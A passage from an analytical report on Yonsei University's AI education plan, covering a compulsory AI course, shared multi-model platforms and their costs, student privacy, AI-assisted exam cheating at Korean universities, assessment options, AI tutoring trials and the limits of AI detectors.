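Nanyang Technological University in Singapore has taken a different approach. The Korea Times' *Korea focuses on AI majors while global universities rewrite rules of education* reports that 5% of its courses include AI now and that it wants to reach 40% by 2030, across all 52 of its undergraduate programmes. Half of those courses, or about a fifth of all Nanyang's courses, will teach students to develop and manage AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The rest will use AI to personalise learning and could be in any subject.

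A single compulsory course reaches students whose departments have no interest in AI, and gives all students a common minimum that later teachers can rely on. A small team can rewrite it every year, which helps because the technology changes so quickly. It is also easy to verify that Yonsei has kept its promise, because anyone can check whether the course exists. A target like Nanyang's is easier to meet in name only, since a professor could add one chatbot exercise and call the course "AI-integrated".

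The case for Nanyang's approach is that first-year students know too little about their subjects to check AI's answers well. A history student can be told in the first semester that language models invent sources, but will only get good at spotting fake ones two or three years later, after reading enough real ones. By then the compulsory course will be over, and some of what it taught about particular tools will be out of date.

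Spreading AI through the curriculum demands much more of the staff, because hundreds of professors have to change courses they may have taught for years. The London School of Economics gives its professors time away from teaching to redesign their courses, according to The Korea Times, and publishes the results. This arrangement costs money and leaves fewer professors available to teach.

Universities also have options between the two. The National University of Singapore made quantitative reasoning and computational thinking compulsory for all undergraduates in a reform begun in 2016, and it wants students to master the basics of their own discipline before they turn to AI. Sunmoon University in Korea plans to have every department offer at least two courses that use AI from 2027, 세계일보 reports. Experienced teachers there will advise colleagues who are new to it.

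Yonsei could do something similar at fairly low cost, because many of its departments already take part in DAICE. It could require each department to run one course, late in the degree, in which students use AI on real problems from their subject and have to find its mistakes. The compulsory first-year course would then be an introduction. Without a later course, students who don't choose DAICE may spend only 2.4% of their degree on AI, which seems too little for what Yoon wants them to be able to do.

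### Finding out whether the course works

The announcement includes no measure of what students will learn. The Education Ministry, by contrast, plans to judge its 20 universities partly by how much their students' AI skills improve, and will review the first year's results in February 2027.

Such improvements may not come from the course. Most students now use AI whether or not anyone teaches them, so they would probably do better on a test in June than in March without it. Questionnaires are even less reliable, because people who have just finished a course tend to feel more confident, and confidence is a doubtful sign of success in a course meant to make students suspicious of fluent answers. Comparing volunteers with other students in 2027 wouldn't show whether the course works either, because the volunteers will probably be more interested in AI to begin with.

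Yonsei will have a better opportunity to test the course in 2028. It will probably have to spread several thousand new students over two semesters anyway, so it could assign them to spring or autumn by lottery. In June, before the autumn group starts, it could give both groups the same set of AI answers, some of them wrong, and compare how many errors each group finds. Apart from chance, the groups would differ only in whether they had taken the course, so any large gap would be good evidence of its effect. The test would cost very little, but Yonsei would have to plan it before registration opens.

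## The shared platform of AI models for students

Yonsei has said very little about its multi-LLM platform, a planned website that will offer several companies' models. 김 and The Korea Times each describe it in about half a sentence. Yonsei doesn't seem to have published a notice naming the models, supplier, usage limits or starting date. Many other Korean universities already run such platforms, and some have published detailed instructions and prices.

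### From login to credits

Kyung Hee University in Seoul opened its platform, ChatKHU, on 3 March 2026. According to the university's *ChatKHU(챗쿠) 윤리 및 이용가이드* (2026), students log in with their ordinary university ID, so they don't need an account with OpenAI or Google. At Incheon National University, users must also consent to the collection of their personal data when they first log in. The university's *AI:NU 사용자 매뉴얼* states that anyone who refuses can't use the service.

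The student then picks a model from a menu. ChatKHU had 34 models in March, including GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released that month. The platform sends the question to the company that runs the chosen model and shows the student the answer. Users can also build their own chatbots from documents such as lecture notes or university rules. When someone asks one of these chatbots a question, the platform searches the documents for relevant passages and sends them to the model with the question.

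AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. ChatKHU multiplies the number of tokens by the model's price and deducts the result from the user's credits. The balance resets every month to 2,000 credits for students and 5,000 for staff. The table shows how much a student can use a few of the models each month at the March prices.

| Model | Credits per 10,000 tokens | Tokens a student can use each month |
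|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 50 | 400,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 800,000 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 5 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2 | 10 million |
| GPT-5 nano | Free | Unlimited |

Long conversations use up credits quickly because the model processes everything that came before each new question. Suppose each question and its answer add 1,000 tokens. Ten unrelated questions take 10,000 tokens in separate chats but 55,000 in a single chat, because the second question takes 2,000, the third 3,000 and so on. Incheon's manual therefore advises users to start a new chat when they change the subject. It also asks them not to type "thank you", since the model will process that too and write a reply.

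The platform also saves the conversation so that the student can return to it. Mindlogic, which developed the platform, currently hosts its databases and servers for Kyung Hee. Kyung Hee wants to move the platform to its own servers and eventually run its own language model there.

### What other universities have chosen

Soongsil University in Seoul gave all its staff and enrolled students free access to paid AI models on 1 September 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Soongsil University Becomes First in Korea to Fully Support Generative AI* reports that the university promised to monitor usage and learning outcomes regularly and to keep costs down. If Soongsil published its findings, Yonsei could draw on more than a year of that experience in its own planning.

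Chonnam National University, in the south-west, followed on 15 December 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jeonnam National University Offers Free Access to Eight Generative AI Tools*. It offers eight services to about 30,000 people. The Korea Times' *Chonnam National University vows to foster AI-powered campus* reports that separate subscriptions to all eight would cost about 200,000 won a month. But Chonnam limits each person's credits, so they don't get the equivalent of eight full subscriptions.

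Yeungnam University, near Daegu, adds credits to everyone's account on the first of each month. 세계일보 reports that two weaker models are free without limit, so a student who runs out of credits can still do simple work. At Incheon, according to the manual, everyone could have only free models for a time if the university as a whole uses up its credits early.

Daegu University's platform automatically assigns tokens according to each student's courses and major, and takes them back when a course or programme ends, 세계일보 reports. This makes sense because students' needs differ. A student writing software for a final-year project may need many times more tokens than one who wants help with a French text, and a flat allowance would be too small for the first and mostly wasted on the second. But students can't use the tokens to explore something unrelated to their courses or continue a project after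 the semester.

Yonsei could combine the two approaches by giving everyone a modest monthly allowance and adding more for particular courses. That would suit its promise to link the platform with its courses. The university could also see which courses use AI without anyone reading what students type.

Seoul National University has chosen a single supplier. 세계일보's *서울대 ‘챗GPT 에듀’ 무료 서비스* (2026) reports that all the university's members have had free access to ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's service for educational institutions, since June 2026. The university also planned to provide OpenAI's programming tools, including the coding agent Codex. Students get one company's full product this way, but they can't compare its answers with a rival's. Comparison would be useful at Yonsei, where Yoon wants students to check AI's answers, although two models can make the same mistake.

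### What it might cost Yonsei

Seoul's city government gives disadvantaged students nine paid AI services through a platform called Seoul Learn AI. 경향신문 puts the allowance at about 20,000 won per student a month. Yonsei probably has between 30,000 and 40,000 students. Giving them all the same allowance would cost 7.2 billion to 9.6 billion won a year, or about 44% to 59% of the plan's average yearly budget.

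Other prices give very different results. Kyung Hee sells 550 extra credits for 1,000 won, so a student's monthly allowance is worth about 3,600 won. The University of Illinois charges $132 a year for a staff licence to ChatGPT Edu, according to its *AI Apps*. An individual ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month in the United States, or $240 a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Won per user a year | 30,000 users (billion won) | 40,000 users (billion won) |
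|---|---|---|---|
| Kyung Hee's student allowance at its top-up price | 44,000 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Illinois' ChatGPT Edu licence | 176,000 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Seoul Learn AI's allowance | 240,000 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Chonnam's eight services at individual prices | 2.4 million | 72 | 96 |

The amount in the last row is far more than Yonsei could pay, and no university buys AI that way. A large customer can negotiate a discount. Most students also won't use their full allowance, which is why Kyung Hee buys a shared "token pool". If Yonsei's students used an average of 40% of an allowance like Seoul Learn's, and the contract charged only for use, the cost would fall from 7.2 billion won to about 2.9 billion. A fixed fee per student wouldn't bring this saving.

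The cost depends as much on what students use the platform for as on how many use it. On Seoul Learn AI, an ordinary exchange takes 1 to 10 credits, an exchange with a file attached takes 40 to 50, and an image takes 100 to 300. A credit is worth 2 won. A student who asks 200 short questions a month, at 5 credits each, costs the city 2,000 won. If the same student also asks a question about each of 60 lecture files and makes 30 images, the cost rises to about 19,000 won, nearly the whole allowance.

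Stronger models also cost more. *돈 냈는데 '사용 한도 초과?'⋯챗GPT·클로드, 얼마나 쓸 수 있나* (최, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that, for certain kinds of work, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber can send about 5 to 45 messages in five hours with its best model, GPT-6 Astra, and 250 to 2,000 with the lighter GPT-5.6 Luna. Students who leave an expensive model selected for every small question could therefore cost a university many times more than necessary. ChatKHU's default model was a paid one, GPT-5.1 Chat, and its guide reminded users to check the setting.

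In roughly the first month of ChatGPT Edu, members of Seoul National University used 62 million credits, worth more than the 3.1 billion won it had budgeted for the whole year, according to 손 (2026), in *대학가 AI 토큰 비용 골치…비용 효율 높이는 활용체계 절실*. At that rate, a full year would have cost over 37 billion won, more than twice the yearly average of Yonsei's entire plan. The university then set individual limits.

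Some of that rush was probably novelty, and a few people with coding agents may have used a large share of the credits. Still, it is the best evidence available on what happens when a big research university opens a powerful AI service to everyone, and Yonsei's students are probably not very different. Yonsei will almost certainly have to set limits. With limits like Kyung Hee's, the platform would be a minor expense, but those limits suit a time when most students used AI by chatting with it. The 400,000 tokens that a Kyung Hee student can use on Claude 4.6 Opus might last a month of short questions, but a coding agent could use them up in an afternoon.

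### The Education Ministry's joint subscription

The Education Ministry announced its 20 billion won AI subscription scheme in early December 2026, just over a week after Yonsei's ceremony. Kim (2026) reports in *University students to get AI subscription access for free* that groups of universities will negotiate jointly with AI companies in January and February, before the service starts in March. In the ministry's November survey, 146 of the 203 universities that responded already supported AI subscriptions in some form, and those in greater Seoul tended to offer more.

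Korea has well over two million students in higher education, so the state's money comes to less than 10,000 won each. Much of the benefit will therefore have to come from lower prices. *내년 3월부터 대학생 생성형 AI 공동구독…미래대응기금 200억 투입* (안, 2026) explains that the ministry wants to use economies of scale in a market where foreign suppliers hold most of the power. This could well work for small colleges, which have little bargaining power. Yonsei would gain less because it is large enough to get a decent offer by itself.

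Yonsei's subsidy would probably be small too. The ministry plans to give more to universities with limited resources, such as small private ones outside the capital region, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to provide free access to paid versions of generative AI services* (2026). Even the average subsidy, about 120 million won per interested university, would cover only 500 students at Seoul Learn's rate.

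Yicai's *韩国将向大学生提供生成式AI付费服务的免费使用权* (2026) reports that universities must also pay for any use above the contract's limit. A university that joined without limiting its students' use could face the same problem as Seoul National, and the ministry wouldn't cover the extra cost.

The joint subscription may help Yonsei more through its timing than its funding, because it could give students access to AI models in time for the new AI course. Yonsei might be waiting for the negotiations, which would explain why it hasn't named a supplier. But it hasn't said whether it is one of the 167 universities that want to join. The ministry has also announced funding only for 2027, while Yonsei's plan runs until 2033.

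An earlier ministry scheme shows the risk of relying on such support. It gives about 120,000 high-school students from poor families or rural schools a multi-LLM service with monthly credit limits. The support began in September 2026 and ends in February 2027. A science teacher points out in 오마이뉴스's *고교생 12만 명에게 유료 AI, 무엇을 가르칠지는 정했습니까* (2026) that the gap may return when it stops. The teacher's larger complaint is that the ministry handed out accounts before deciding what students should learn with them. Yonsei does intend to have a course.

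### Who can see what students type

A student's questions to an AI model may reveal an illness, a dispute with a supervisor, or how little the student understood of a lecture. On most of these platforms, the text passes through at least two outside companies, the one that runs the platform and the one that runs the model.

Incheon says that the models don't learn from what users enter, but still tells them to leave out grades, identity numbers and confidential documents. In its guide, Kyung Hee promises strict security in a private cloud that sends no data outside, but also forbids users to enter names, student numbers or unpublished research data. The ban reflects the risk better than the promise does, because a question for a commercial model normally has to reach that model's supplier. Seoul Learn AI automatically hides names and email addresses, which helps, but software can't easily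 hide a description of someone that any classmate would recognise.

Universities also disagree about how much of their users' data they should see. Yeungnam says that only the user, not administrators, can view a chat history. The Asia Business Daily's *Hallym University Introduces 27 Multi-LLMs...Expands AI Use Across Education, Research, and Administration* reports that the university, in Chuncheon, owns and manages the data from its platform and plans to use them to identify students' learning patterns and researchers' needs.

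A university could use Hallym's approach to learn which topics confuse hundreds of students at once. But students who think the university may be watching will probably ask fewer honest questions, and those who most need help have the most reason to hide it. Yeungnam's rule therefore seems the better default for Yonsei. Yonsei could still count credits by course and model, which would be enough to manage the budget.

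Consent is also a problem. If the compulsory course requires the platform, students who refuse to share personal data can't easily do the coursework, so their consent isn't really voluntary. Yonsei would need to offer another way to complete the exercises, or collect so little data that few students would object.

Yonsei's rules may limit the platform's value for graduate students. Under a guideline for researchers from 연세대학교 (2025), posted on its architecture department's website, they should not put unpublished drafts, raw data or patent material into AI services on outside servers. If that rule covers the new platform, doctoral students could ask it to explain a statistical method but not to look for errors in their unpublished results. Yonsei could avoid this restriction by running an open model on its own computers, which the guideline already allows for, although such models are usually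 weaker than the best commercial ones.

### Suppliers and unequal access

A university that uses several AI suppliers can shift more of its work to the others when one raises its prices. Seoul National is less able to do this. But a multi-LLM platform also makes the university dependent on the company that provides the platform. Mindlogic built Kyung Hee's platform, and its own model, SAIT 2 Pro, is also available at Yeungnam and Incheon, so Mindlogic may well supply all three platforms. Before signing with a platform provider, Yonsei should make sure that it can move its chat histories and custom chatbots elsewhere.

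Most of the popular models are American, and 손 reports concern among Korean educators about how much money universities are sending abroad. There may soon be more domestic alternatives. According to Infobae's *Corea del Sur proporcionará a universitarios acceso gratuito a plataformas de IA* (2026), the Science Ministry said it would start public AI services on 15 December 2026, using Korean companies' own models, which reach about 90% of the performance of paid versions. That would be good enough for much of what students do. If Yonsei sent simple questions to cheap or domestic models, it could save its credits for work that needs the best models.

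The main argument for Yonsei paying for a shared platform is fairness. Korea JoongAng Daily's *In Korea, the best grades may go to the student* describes a sociology student in Seoul who spends $200 a month on ChatGPT Pro, about 26 hours' pay at the minimum wage. In a survey of more than 17,000 middle- and high-school students, 16.8% of those in Seoul paid for AI, compared with 10.3% outside the capital region. Some of Yonsei's new students will therefore arrive with much more practice using AI than others.

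A shared platform would help students who now have only free tools, whether or not it improves their learning. It won't make access equal, though. The sociology student's subscription costs about 75 times the value of Kyung Hee's monthly allowance, and Kyung Hee lets students buy extra credits when they run out, so students from richer families can still get more access. Providing extra credits for courses that need them, as Daegu does, would be fairer.

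Yonsei also needs to decide who counts as a student. Kyung Hee excludes students on leave, exchange students and those who have finished their coursework but not yet graduated. If Yonsei copied those rules, its platform for "all students" would leave out the many Korean men who interrupt their degrees for military service, as well as doctoral candidates who have finished their coursework but are still writing their theses.

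## Examinations, cheating and what students learn with AI

On 15 October 2025, a year before Yonsei presented its plan, many of its students used AI to cheat on an online multiple-choice midterm in "Natural Language Processing (NLP) and ChatGPT", a third-year course with about 600 students. They had to film their screens, hands and faces throughout and submit the footage, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Mass AI cheating scandal uncovered at Yonsei University* (2025). Some angled the camera to leave a blind spot or opened extra windows. *Mass cheating scandal at prestigious South Korean university Yonsei* (Lee, 2025) reports that others pasted screenshots of the questions into ChatGPT.

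Nobody knows how many students cheated, and the true number could be anywhere from about 40 to more than 300. The professor found evidence against dozens of students in the footage, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, and Yonsei told Lee that about 40 had reported themselves. The larger estimates come from an anonymous poll on Everytime, a Korean student forum. Times Higher Education's *Mass cheating case exposes South Korea’s assessment crisis* (2025) puts the later count at 211 admissions among 387 votes, or 55%, but the poll was on a general Yonsei board where people outside the course could vote.

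The professor said students who confessed to cheating would get a zero for the exam and no further penalty. Cheaters who did not confess risked suspension for a fixed period, according to the daily 국민일보. The offer was sensible, but it mainly gave students a reason to confess if they thought their footage looked incriminating, and those who had cheated out of the camera's view could still do better by saying nothing.

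Yoon told the university's administrators to strengthen the rules before the December finals. The course held its final exam in person but kept its quizzes online. In December Yonsei found more cheating in the same course, this time in a quiz taken by about 200 students, according to The Korea Times' *Online finals at Korean universities again marred by cheating* (2025). Students had swapped questions and answers in anonymous chat rooms and shared exam content through Google Docs. Neither requires AI, so Yonsei's problem was partly AI and partly the difficulty of testing hundreds of students it couldn't see.

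The course is almost certainly a core course in DAICE, Yonsei's AI concentration major. Yonsei lists a DAICE core course with the same name, although press reports of the cheating don't mention DAICE. If all 600 places count as DAICE enrolments, this class would account for more than a quarter of the roughly 2,100 enrolments the programme seems to gain each semester. Yonsei has had trouble finding out what students in such a large class learned.

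### Yonsei's rules and everyone else's

Yonsei already had rules on AI when the cheating happened. It issued guidelines for students in May 2024 and updated those for teaching staff in September 2025. Under the staff guidelines, teachers should set problems that are hard for AI and state in the syllabus whether students may use it, according to 국민일보. The guidelines contained no specific measures against cheating, and The Korea Times describes them as largely advisory.

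A Yonsei business student interviewed in *'You're wearing glasses?* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) said that by June 2026 the university was advising professors to avoid online, open-book and AI-assisted exams, but left the decision to them. The student added that courses in the business major ban AI in exams, and that some ask students to list the tools and prompts they used for assignments. At the end of August, Yonsei was still discussing stronger guidelines, including rules on AI glasses, according to *안 쓰면 나만 뒤처져"…2학기 개강 앞둔 대학가, AI 활용 기준 '혼란'* (유, 2026).

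An AI professor at Chung-Ang University in Seoul told 유 that a university can't realistically impose binding standards on every course, because professors have authority over their own teaching and exams. That may be right for most courses, but Yonsei's leaders have decided that every new student must take "AI and Modern Society", and they could reasonably decide how to examine it too.

Yonsei's August 2025 guidance for researchers is stricter. It bars them from listing AI as an author and requires them to disclose the tool, its version, its maker and what they used it for. Yonsei may treat deliberate omission as research misconduct. Researchers may use AI for support such as editing, translation and organising material, but not to generate original ideas, hypotheses, data, analysis or interpretations. Taken literally, this would stop a chemist from asking a model to suggest a hypothesis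 to test. Yonsei will probably have to relax that rule if it wants AI to change how its researchers work.

Most Korean universities had no AI policy in 2024. Two often-repeated figures, that 71% of them lacked guidelines and that more than 90% of students used AI for assignments, are not quite right. Korea JoongAng Daily attributes both to the Korea Research Institute for Vocational Education and Training, but they come from separate surveys.

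The first figure comes from the Korean Council for University Education (KCUE), which received answers from the presidents of 131 universities (KCUE, 2024). KCUE later noted that 30 of these universities had adopted a policy, which leaves 101, or 77.1%, without one. Lee gives the same percentage, but Korea JoongAng Daily gives 71.1%, which is probably a misprint because no whole number of universities out of 131 comes to 71.1%.

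The vocational institute's figure for students comes from an August 2024 survey of 726 people. All of them had already used generative AI, so it isn't surprising that 91.7% had used it to find material for assignments. 77.8% had used it for writing. 세계일보, which reports these results, also cites a different institute's finding that 68% of university and graduate students outside the labour force used generative AI in 2025. The share of all students who use it for assignments was therefore probably well below 90% when people began quoting that number, though it may have reached that level since.

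In KCUE's survey of early 2026, 56 of 140 universities had an AI policy and another 56 were considering one. The other 28 had no rules and no plans for any, according to 김 (2026), in *대학가, AI 규정 제도화 속도…10곳 중 8곳 도입·검토*. The share without a policy in force had thus fallen from 77% to 60%.

The Education Ministry began drafting national guidelines after the cheating at Yonsei and other leading universities. Its February 2026 draft recommended offline exams, 동아일보 reported. The ministry released the guidelines in August, and they mainly recommend setting limits on AI use course by course and having students disclose how they used it, according to the student news site 스포트라이트유. Yonsei's own rules were already similar, so the national guidelines probably won't change them much.

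Rules also have little effect if teachers don't explain them. Researchers led by Bae Sang-hoon and Han Song-i asked 404 students at four universities about learning with AI, 세계일보 reports. Students gave 3.60 out of 4 to the expectation that AI would make their learning more efficient, and 3.34 to questions about turning to AI before their professor. They gave the lowest score, 2.33, to guidance in class on how to use AI, the rules and how to cite it.

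### Can students learn to question AI?

Yonsei's plan assumes that students can learn to question AI's answers. The cheating case is discouraging, because students on a course about language models presumably knew that the models make mistakes. But it isn't a very good test of that assumption, because students may know how to check an answer and still not bother. One Everytime user quoted by Lee had pasted test questions into ChatGPT and found that it got most of them right. On an exam like that, checking takes time and rarely improves the grade.

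Several randomised trials have tested whether AI tutors help students learn. They did not test lessons in checking AI output, but they are relevant to Yonsei because people need to know a subject before they can spot mistakes in it.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to three groups for four mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised on problems and took a test without AI or notes. One group practised with only books and notes. Another could also use GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. The third had a version of GPT-4 with safeguards. Its instructions included the correct solutions and common mistakes, and required it to give hints instead of answers.

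During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the safeguarded tutor scored 127% higher. On the test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The safeguards removed most of this harm, but students who had used the tutor did no better than the group with books.

Many users of the ordinary chatbot had simply asked it for the answer, even though it was wrong about half the time on these problems. They also did not realise that they had learned less. According to 아이뉴스24, a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology similarly warned in August 2026 that students who get a correct answer from AI may overestimate how well they understand it.

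Three trials reported in 2026 had very different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* came out in June, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* in August, and Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* in October.

| Trial | Setting | What students received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Sierra Leone | Eight weeks with a Gemini tutor, led by teachers | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations; stronger students gained most |
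| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor |
| Liu and colleagues | 30 instructors at a US university | Access to an AI tutor built into the course | Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower, comparing sections of the same course |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the gain in Sierra Leone would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and the loss at the American university would move the same student down to about the 36th.

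Guidance probably explains part of the difference. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions and could keep students working. In Tennessee, students seldom used the tutor, so it couldn't help or harm them much. The Turkish results suggest that the tool's design matters too, because both AI groups used versions of the same model.

The effect of AI also depends on what it replaces. A student who is stuck with nobody to ask may learn a lot from a chatbot, but one who would have worked out the problem in ten minutes loses that practice by asking for the answer. This could explain why Liu and colleagues found that access lowered grades at a university, where students already had lecturers, textbooks and classmates, though the result could have other causes. Thirty instructors is a fairly small sample when results depend so much on how each one teaches, and final grades are a less uniform measure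 than a common test.

AI may widen the gap between stronger and weaker students. In Sierra Leone, the stronger students gained most, perhaps because they could ask better questions and follow the explanations. Yonsei admits very strong students, which is encouraging, but a literature student taking a first Python course is still a beginner.

Yonsei most resembles the American university, followed probably by the Turkish group that had an ordinary chatbot. Its planned platform will offer general commercial models, and students will use them mostly on their own, for work that counts towards a grade. The favourable result from Sierra Leone is the least relevant. Platforms like Kyung Hee's let users make custom chatbots, so Yonsei's lecturers could build tutors with safeguards. But a student who is tired of hints could pick an ordinary model from the same menu and get the whole answer. The Turkish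 safeguards worked in a classroom where students had only the tool they were given, and Yonsei can't easily impose that limit on students working in a dormitory.

So there is little reason to expect that access to AI alone will make Yonsei's students better at questioning it. A well-designed course might, but these trials can't show whether Yonsei's courses will. Much will depend on whether students earn exam marks for checking AI's answers.

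### Supervised exams

Early in 2026, KCUE asked university presidents how to make assessment trustworthy now that students have AI. Clearer criteria and more assessment of the work process tied for first with 199 points each, and face-to-face assessment came third with 148 (KCUE, 2026). Clear criteria are useful, but they wouldn't have stopped the cheating at Yonsei, where AI was clearly forbidden.

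Supervised exams are the most direct remedy for cheating with AI. At DGIST, a science and technology university in Daegu, eight teaching assistants watched 300 students write code by hand in an exam, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul National University faces rising academic misconduct cases involving AI* (2026). One assistant said the exam, unlike assignments, clearly showed each student's level.

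Yonsei could afford to do the same. If about 2,000 students take the compulsory course each semester, it would need 53 assistants at DGIST's ratio. Paying each assistant 20,000 won an hour for three hours would cost about 3 million won per exam, which is trivial in a plan of 130 billion won. Finding rooms and marking 2,000 handwritten papers would be harder. Yonsei has some help with marking, as 세계일보 reports that the university adopted Gradescope in the first semester of 2026 after a trial. In a trial at Seoul National University, the software grouped similar answers so that assistants could review them and apply the same standard.

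Supervising online exams by video is much less reliable. A teaching assistant for an online course of about 200 students told 유 that three assistants can only look for suspicious movements and cameras that are off. In October 2026, Konkuk University in Seoul cancelled a midterm it had monitored live over video after a student boasted of scoring 99 with AI. About 600 students must resit it in person on the day of their final, according to 세계일보's *AI 써서 99점 받았다” 자랑글에 발칵…건국대, 600명 전원 대면 재시험*.

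Software that tracks open windows isn't enough either. At Seoul National University, it recorded that about half of the 36 students in one online exam had opened other windows, but not what was in them. The professor cancelled the scores and set an assignment instead, which students could presumably also do with AI. Holding an exam in person doesn't always prevent cheating if students have computers. Times Higher Education reports that students at the same university used AI in a statistics exam held on campus.

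AI glasses create a further weakness. On 10 October 2026 a proctor caught an applicant wearing them in Yonsei's entrance exam, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Student caught using AI smart glasses in Yonsei entrance exam* (2026). Staff had inspected everyone's glasses beforehand, but the applicant apparently changed pairs after receiving the paper. Such glasses can photograph a question and display an answer on the lens. One pair costs about 800,000 won. Schools can confiscate phones, but many students need glasses to read the exam. Proctors will have to keep checking during the test, so Yonsei may need more proctors than DGIST did.

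The average score at Brown University in the United States fell from 96 in a take-home exam to 48 in a supervised, in-person exam, according to 이 (2026), in *전 세계 대학가 AI 부정행위 비상, 만점 3배 늘자 5.8만명 재시험*. Cheating probably explains much of the fall, but students may also have more time and less stress at home.

Some students in Seoul call handwritten exams a step backward, and they have a point, since no employer would make a programmer work without looking anything up. But a supervised exam only has to establish that students understand enough to judge AI output. It need not cover everything they should be able to do.

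### Oral exams

Oral exams test that understanding more directly. Park Kyoung-soo, a computer science professor at Seoul National University, suspected that students had used AI for coding assignments in a course that banned it. Twenty-five of the 62 students came forward. Park then interviewed the whole class, and 11 more confessed, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Prompt and punishment* (2026). Some couldn't explain the code they had handed in. Park gave the first 25 students zeros on those assignments and the other 11 a D minus for the course.

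The student government complained that human code can resemble AI's and that the standard of proof was unclear. Park replied that all 36 students had admitted using AI. Their confessions mostly settle this dispute, but a nervous student who wrote their own code might still explain it badly in an oral exam. Oral exams are better at measuring understanding than at proving guilt, so Yonsei should probably use them more for grading than for discipline.

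The main drawback of oral exams is the time they take. Fifteen minutes with each of about 4,000 new students would take 1,000 hours a year. If Yonsei taught the compulsory course in classes of 40, with about 17 lecturers, each lecturer would spend about 59 hours on them, which seems manageable. If four lecturers taught classes of 200, each would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Class size will therefore largely determine which exams are possible.

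Jaeseung Jeong, a neuroscientist at the science university KAIST, wants AI to question students in exams. Jeong used to give students 24 hours to answer open-ended questions with any materials they liked, but stopped after AI produced answers worthy of an A. In the replacement, Socratest, students talk to an on-screen version of the professor, and AI evaluates the conversation and assigns a grade, according to Jeong (2026), in *'AI Glasses' Cheating Scandal...Professor Jaeseung Jeong Says Oral Exams Will Become Common*. Jeong thinks a fair grade requires two or three hours of conversation with each student, which no human examiner could manage for a large class.

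AI examiners could make oral exams affordable, but a student alone at a computer might get answers from another AI, so somebody would still have to supervise the room. Yonsei would also need to compare the AI's grades with those of human examiners, particularly for international students, whose spoken Korean may make them seem to know less than they do.

### Assessing the process

University presidents like process assessment, in which teachers grade projects, portfolios and practical work as they develop. It rewards regular effort, and a teacher who has seen a student's earlier drafts is more likely to notice when a later one doesn't follow from them. But AI can write drafts too, including rough early ones. Reading everyone's drafts also takes far longer than marking one final essay, so the method works best in small classes.

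The grading of one Yonsei course in 2025 shows how weak continuous assessment can become online. Students in "Artificial Intelligence and Financial Engineering", which used recorded videos, earned 52% of their marks for attendance, 12% for weekly assignments and 36% for a final assignment, and nobody had to watch them do any of it. SBS, a Korean broadcaster, reported that one student wrote in a review that they had run old answers through GPT, tidied the format and submitted the result.

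A professor at Gyeongin National University of Education has students write about a page in class on what they have just learned, 세계일보 reports. The teacher can watch them work, and a page is short enough to read quickly. Yonsei could do this in the compulsory course even with fairly large classes, perhaps by marking only a random selection each week.

### Allowing AI and asking for disclosure

Teachers can also let students use AI and ask them to explain how they used it. This avoids a ban that many would ignore and is closer to how graduates will work. But Yonsei has already had a bad experience with letting students use AI. In the spring semester of 2026, more than 500 students took an online data analysis course whose exams allowed AI and banned only copying its answers word for word. A third of them scored at least 390 out of 400 on each exam, and 84% got an A, according to SBS.

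An SBS reporter who had never taken the course gave the questions to an AI model, which answered them in less than a minute and matched 95% of the official answers. The rule against copying tested whether students could rephrase an answer, which has little to do with whether they could judge it. Yonsei responded by promising more questions on application and analysis so that AI alone couldn't easily earn full marks. That may help for a while, but the models keep improving, and the MIT committee found that AI can already do much of undergraduates' work on papers, mathematics and coding.

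Teachers usually can't verify what students disclose about their AI use. A student can report a grammar check and leave out the prompt that produced the argument. If markers then give honest users lower grades, students will soon learn to disclose less. Avoiding AI can also lower a student's grade. One student told 유 of losing many marks for grammar on an English essay written without AI, and has used it for every assignment since.

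Gachon University is trying to grade how well students work with AI. It first trained 60 professors for 60 hours each and paid each of them 5 million won to develop courses, 동아일보 reports, for a total of 300 million won in payments. Paying 17 Yonsei lecturers the same amount would cost 85 million won, about half a per cent of the plan's average annual budget. But the training will achieve little if AI can still answer the exam questions unaided.

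### The errors of AI detectors

Detection software is meant to spare universities most of this work by estimating, from patterns in a text, how likely it is that AI wrote it. SKKU, a university in Seoul, warns its teachers that such programs can't establish with certainty whether AI wrote a text. Yonsei's guidance for researchers also treats detector results only as a reference.

Even a fairly accurate AI detector can wrongly flag many students. Suppose 100 students in a class of 600 used AI, and the detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 4% of the others. It would flag 80 students who used AI and 20 who didn't, so one accusation in five would be false. If only 20 students had used AI, it would flag 16 of them and about 23 innocent students, so most accusations would be false.

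A Seoul high school recently faced this uncertainty. A detector flagged the work of about 170 of roughly 240 students, but only slightly more than ten students admitted using AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Used AI?*. The school couldn't tell how many of the other flagged students were innocent and made everyone redo the assignment, including those who had done it honestly.

Human markers may miss nearly all AI-written work. 세계일보 reports that researchers at the University of Reading in Britain submitted 33 ChatGPT answers to online psychology assessments, and markers flagged only one. On average, the AI answers scored higher than real students' answers. Official counts of cheating are therefore likely to be far too low. The Asia Business Daily's *224 Cases of Academic Misconduct at Universities in 5 Years* lists only that many cases at 49 Korean universities between 2020 and November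 2025. Text detectors are useless for multiple-choice exams like Yonsei's midterm because students don't write any text.

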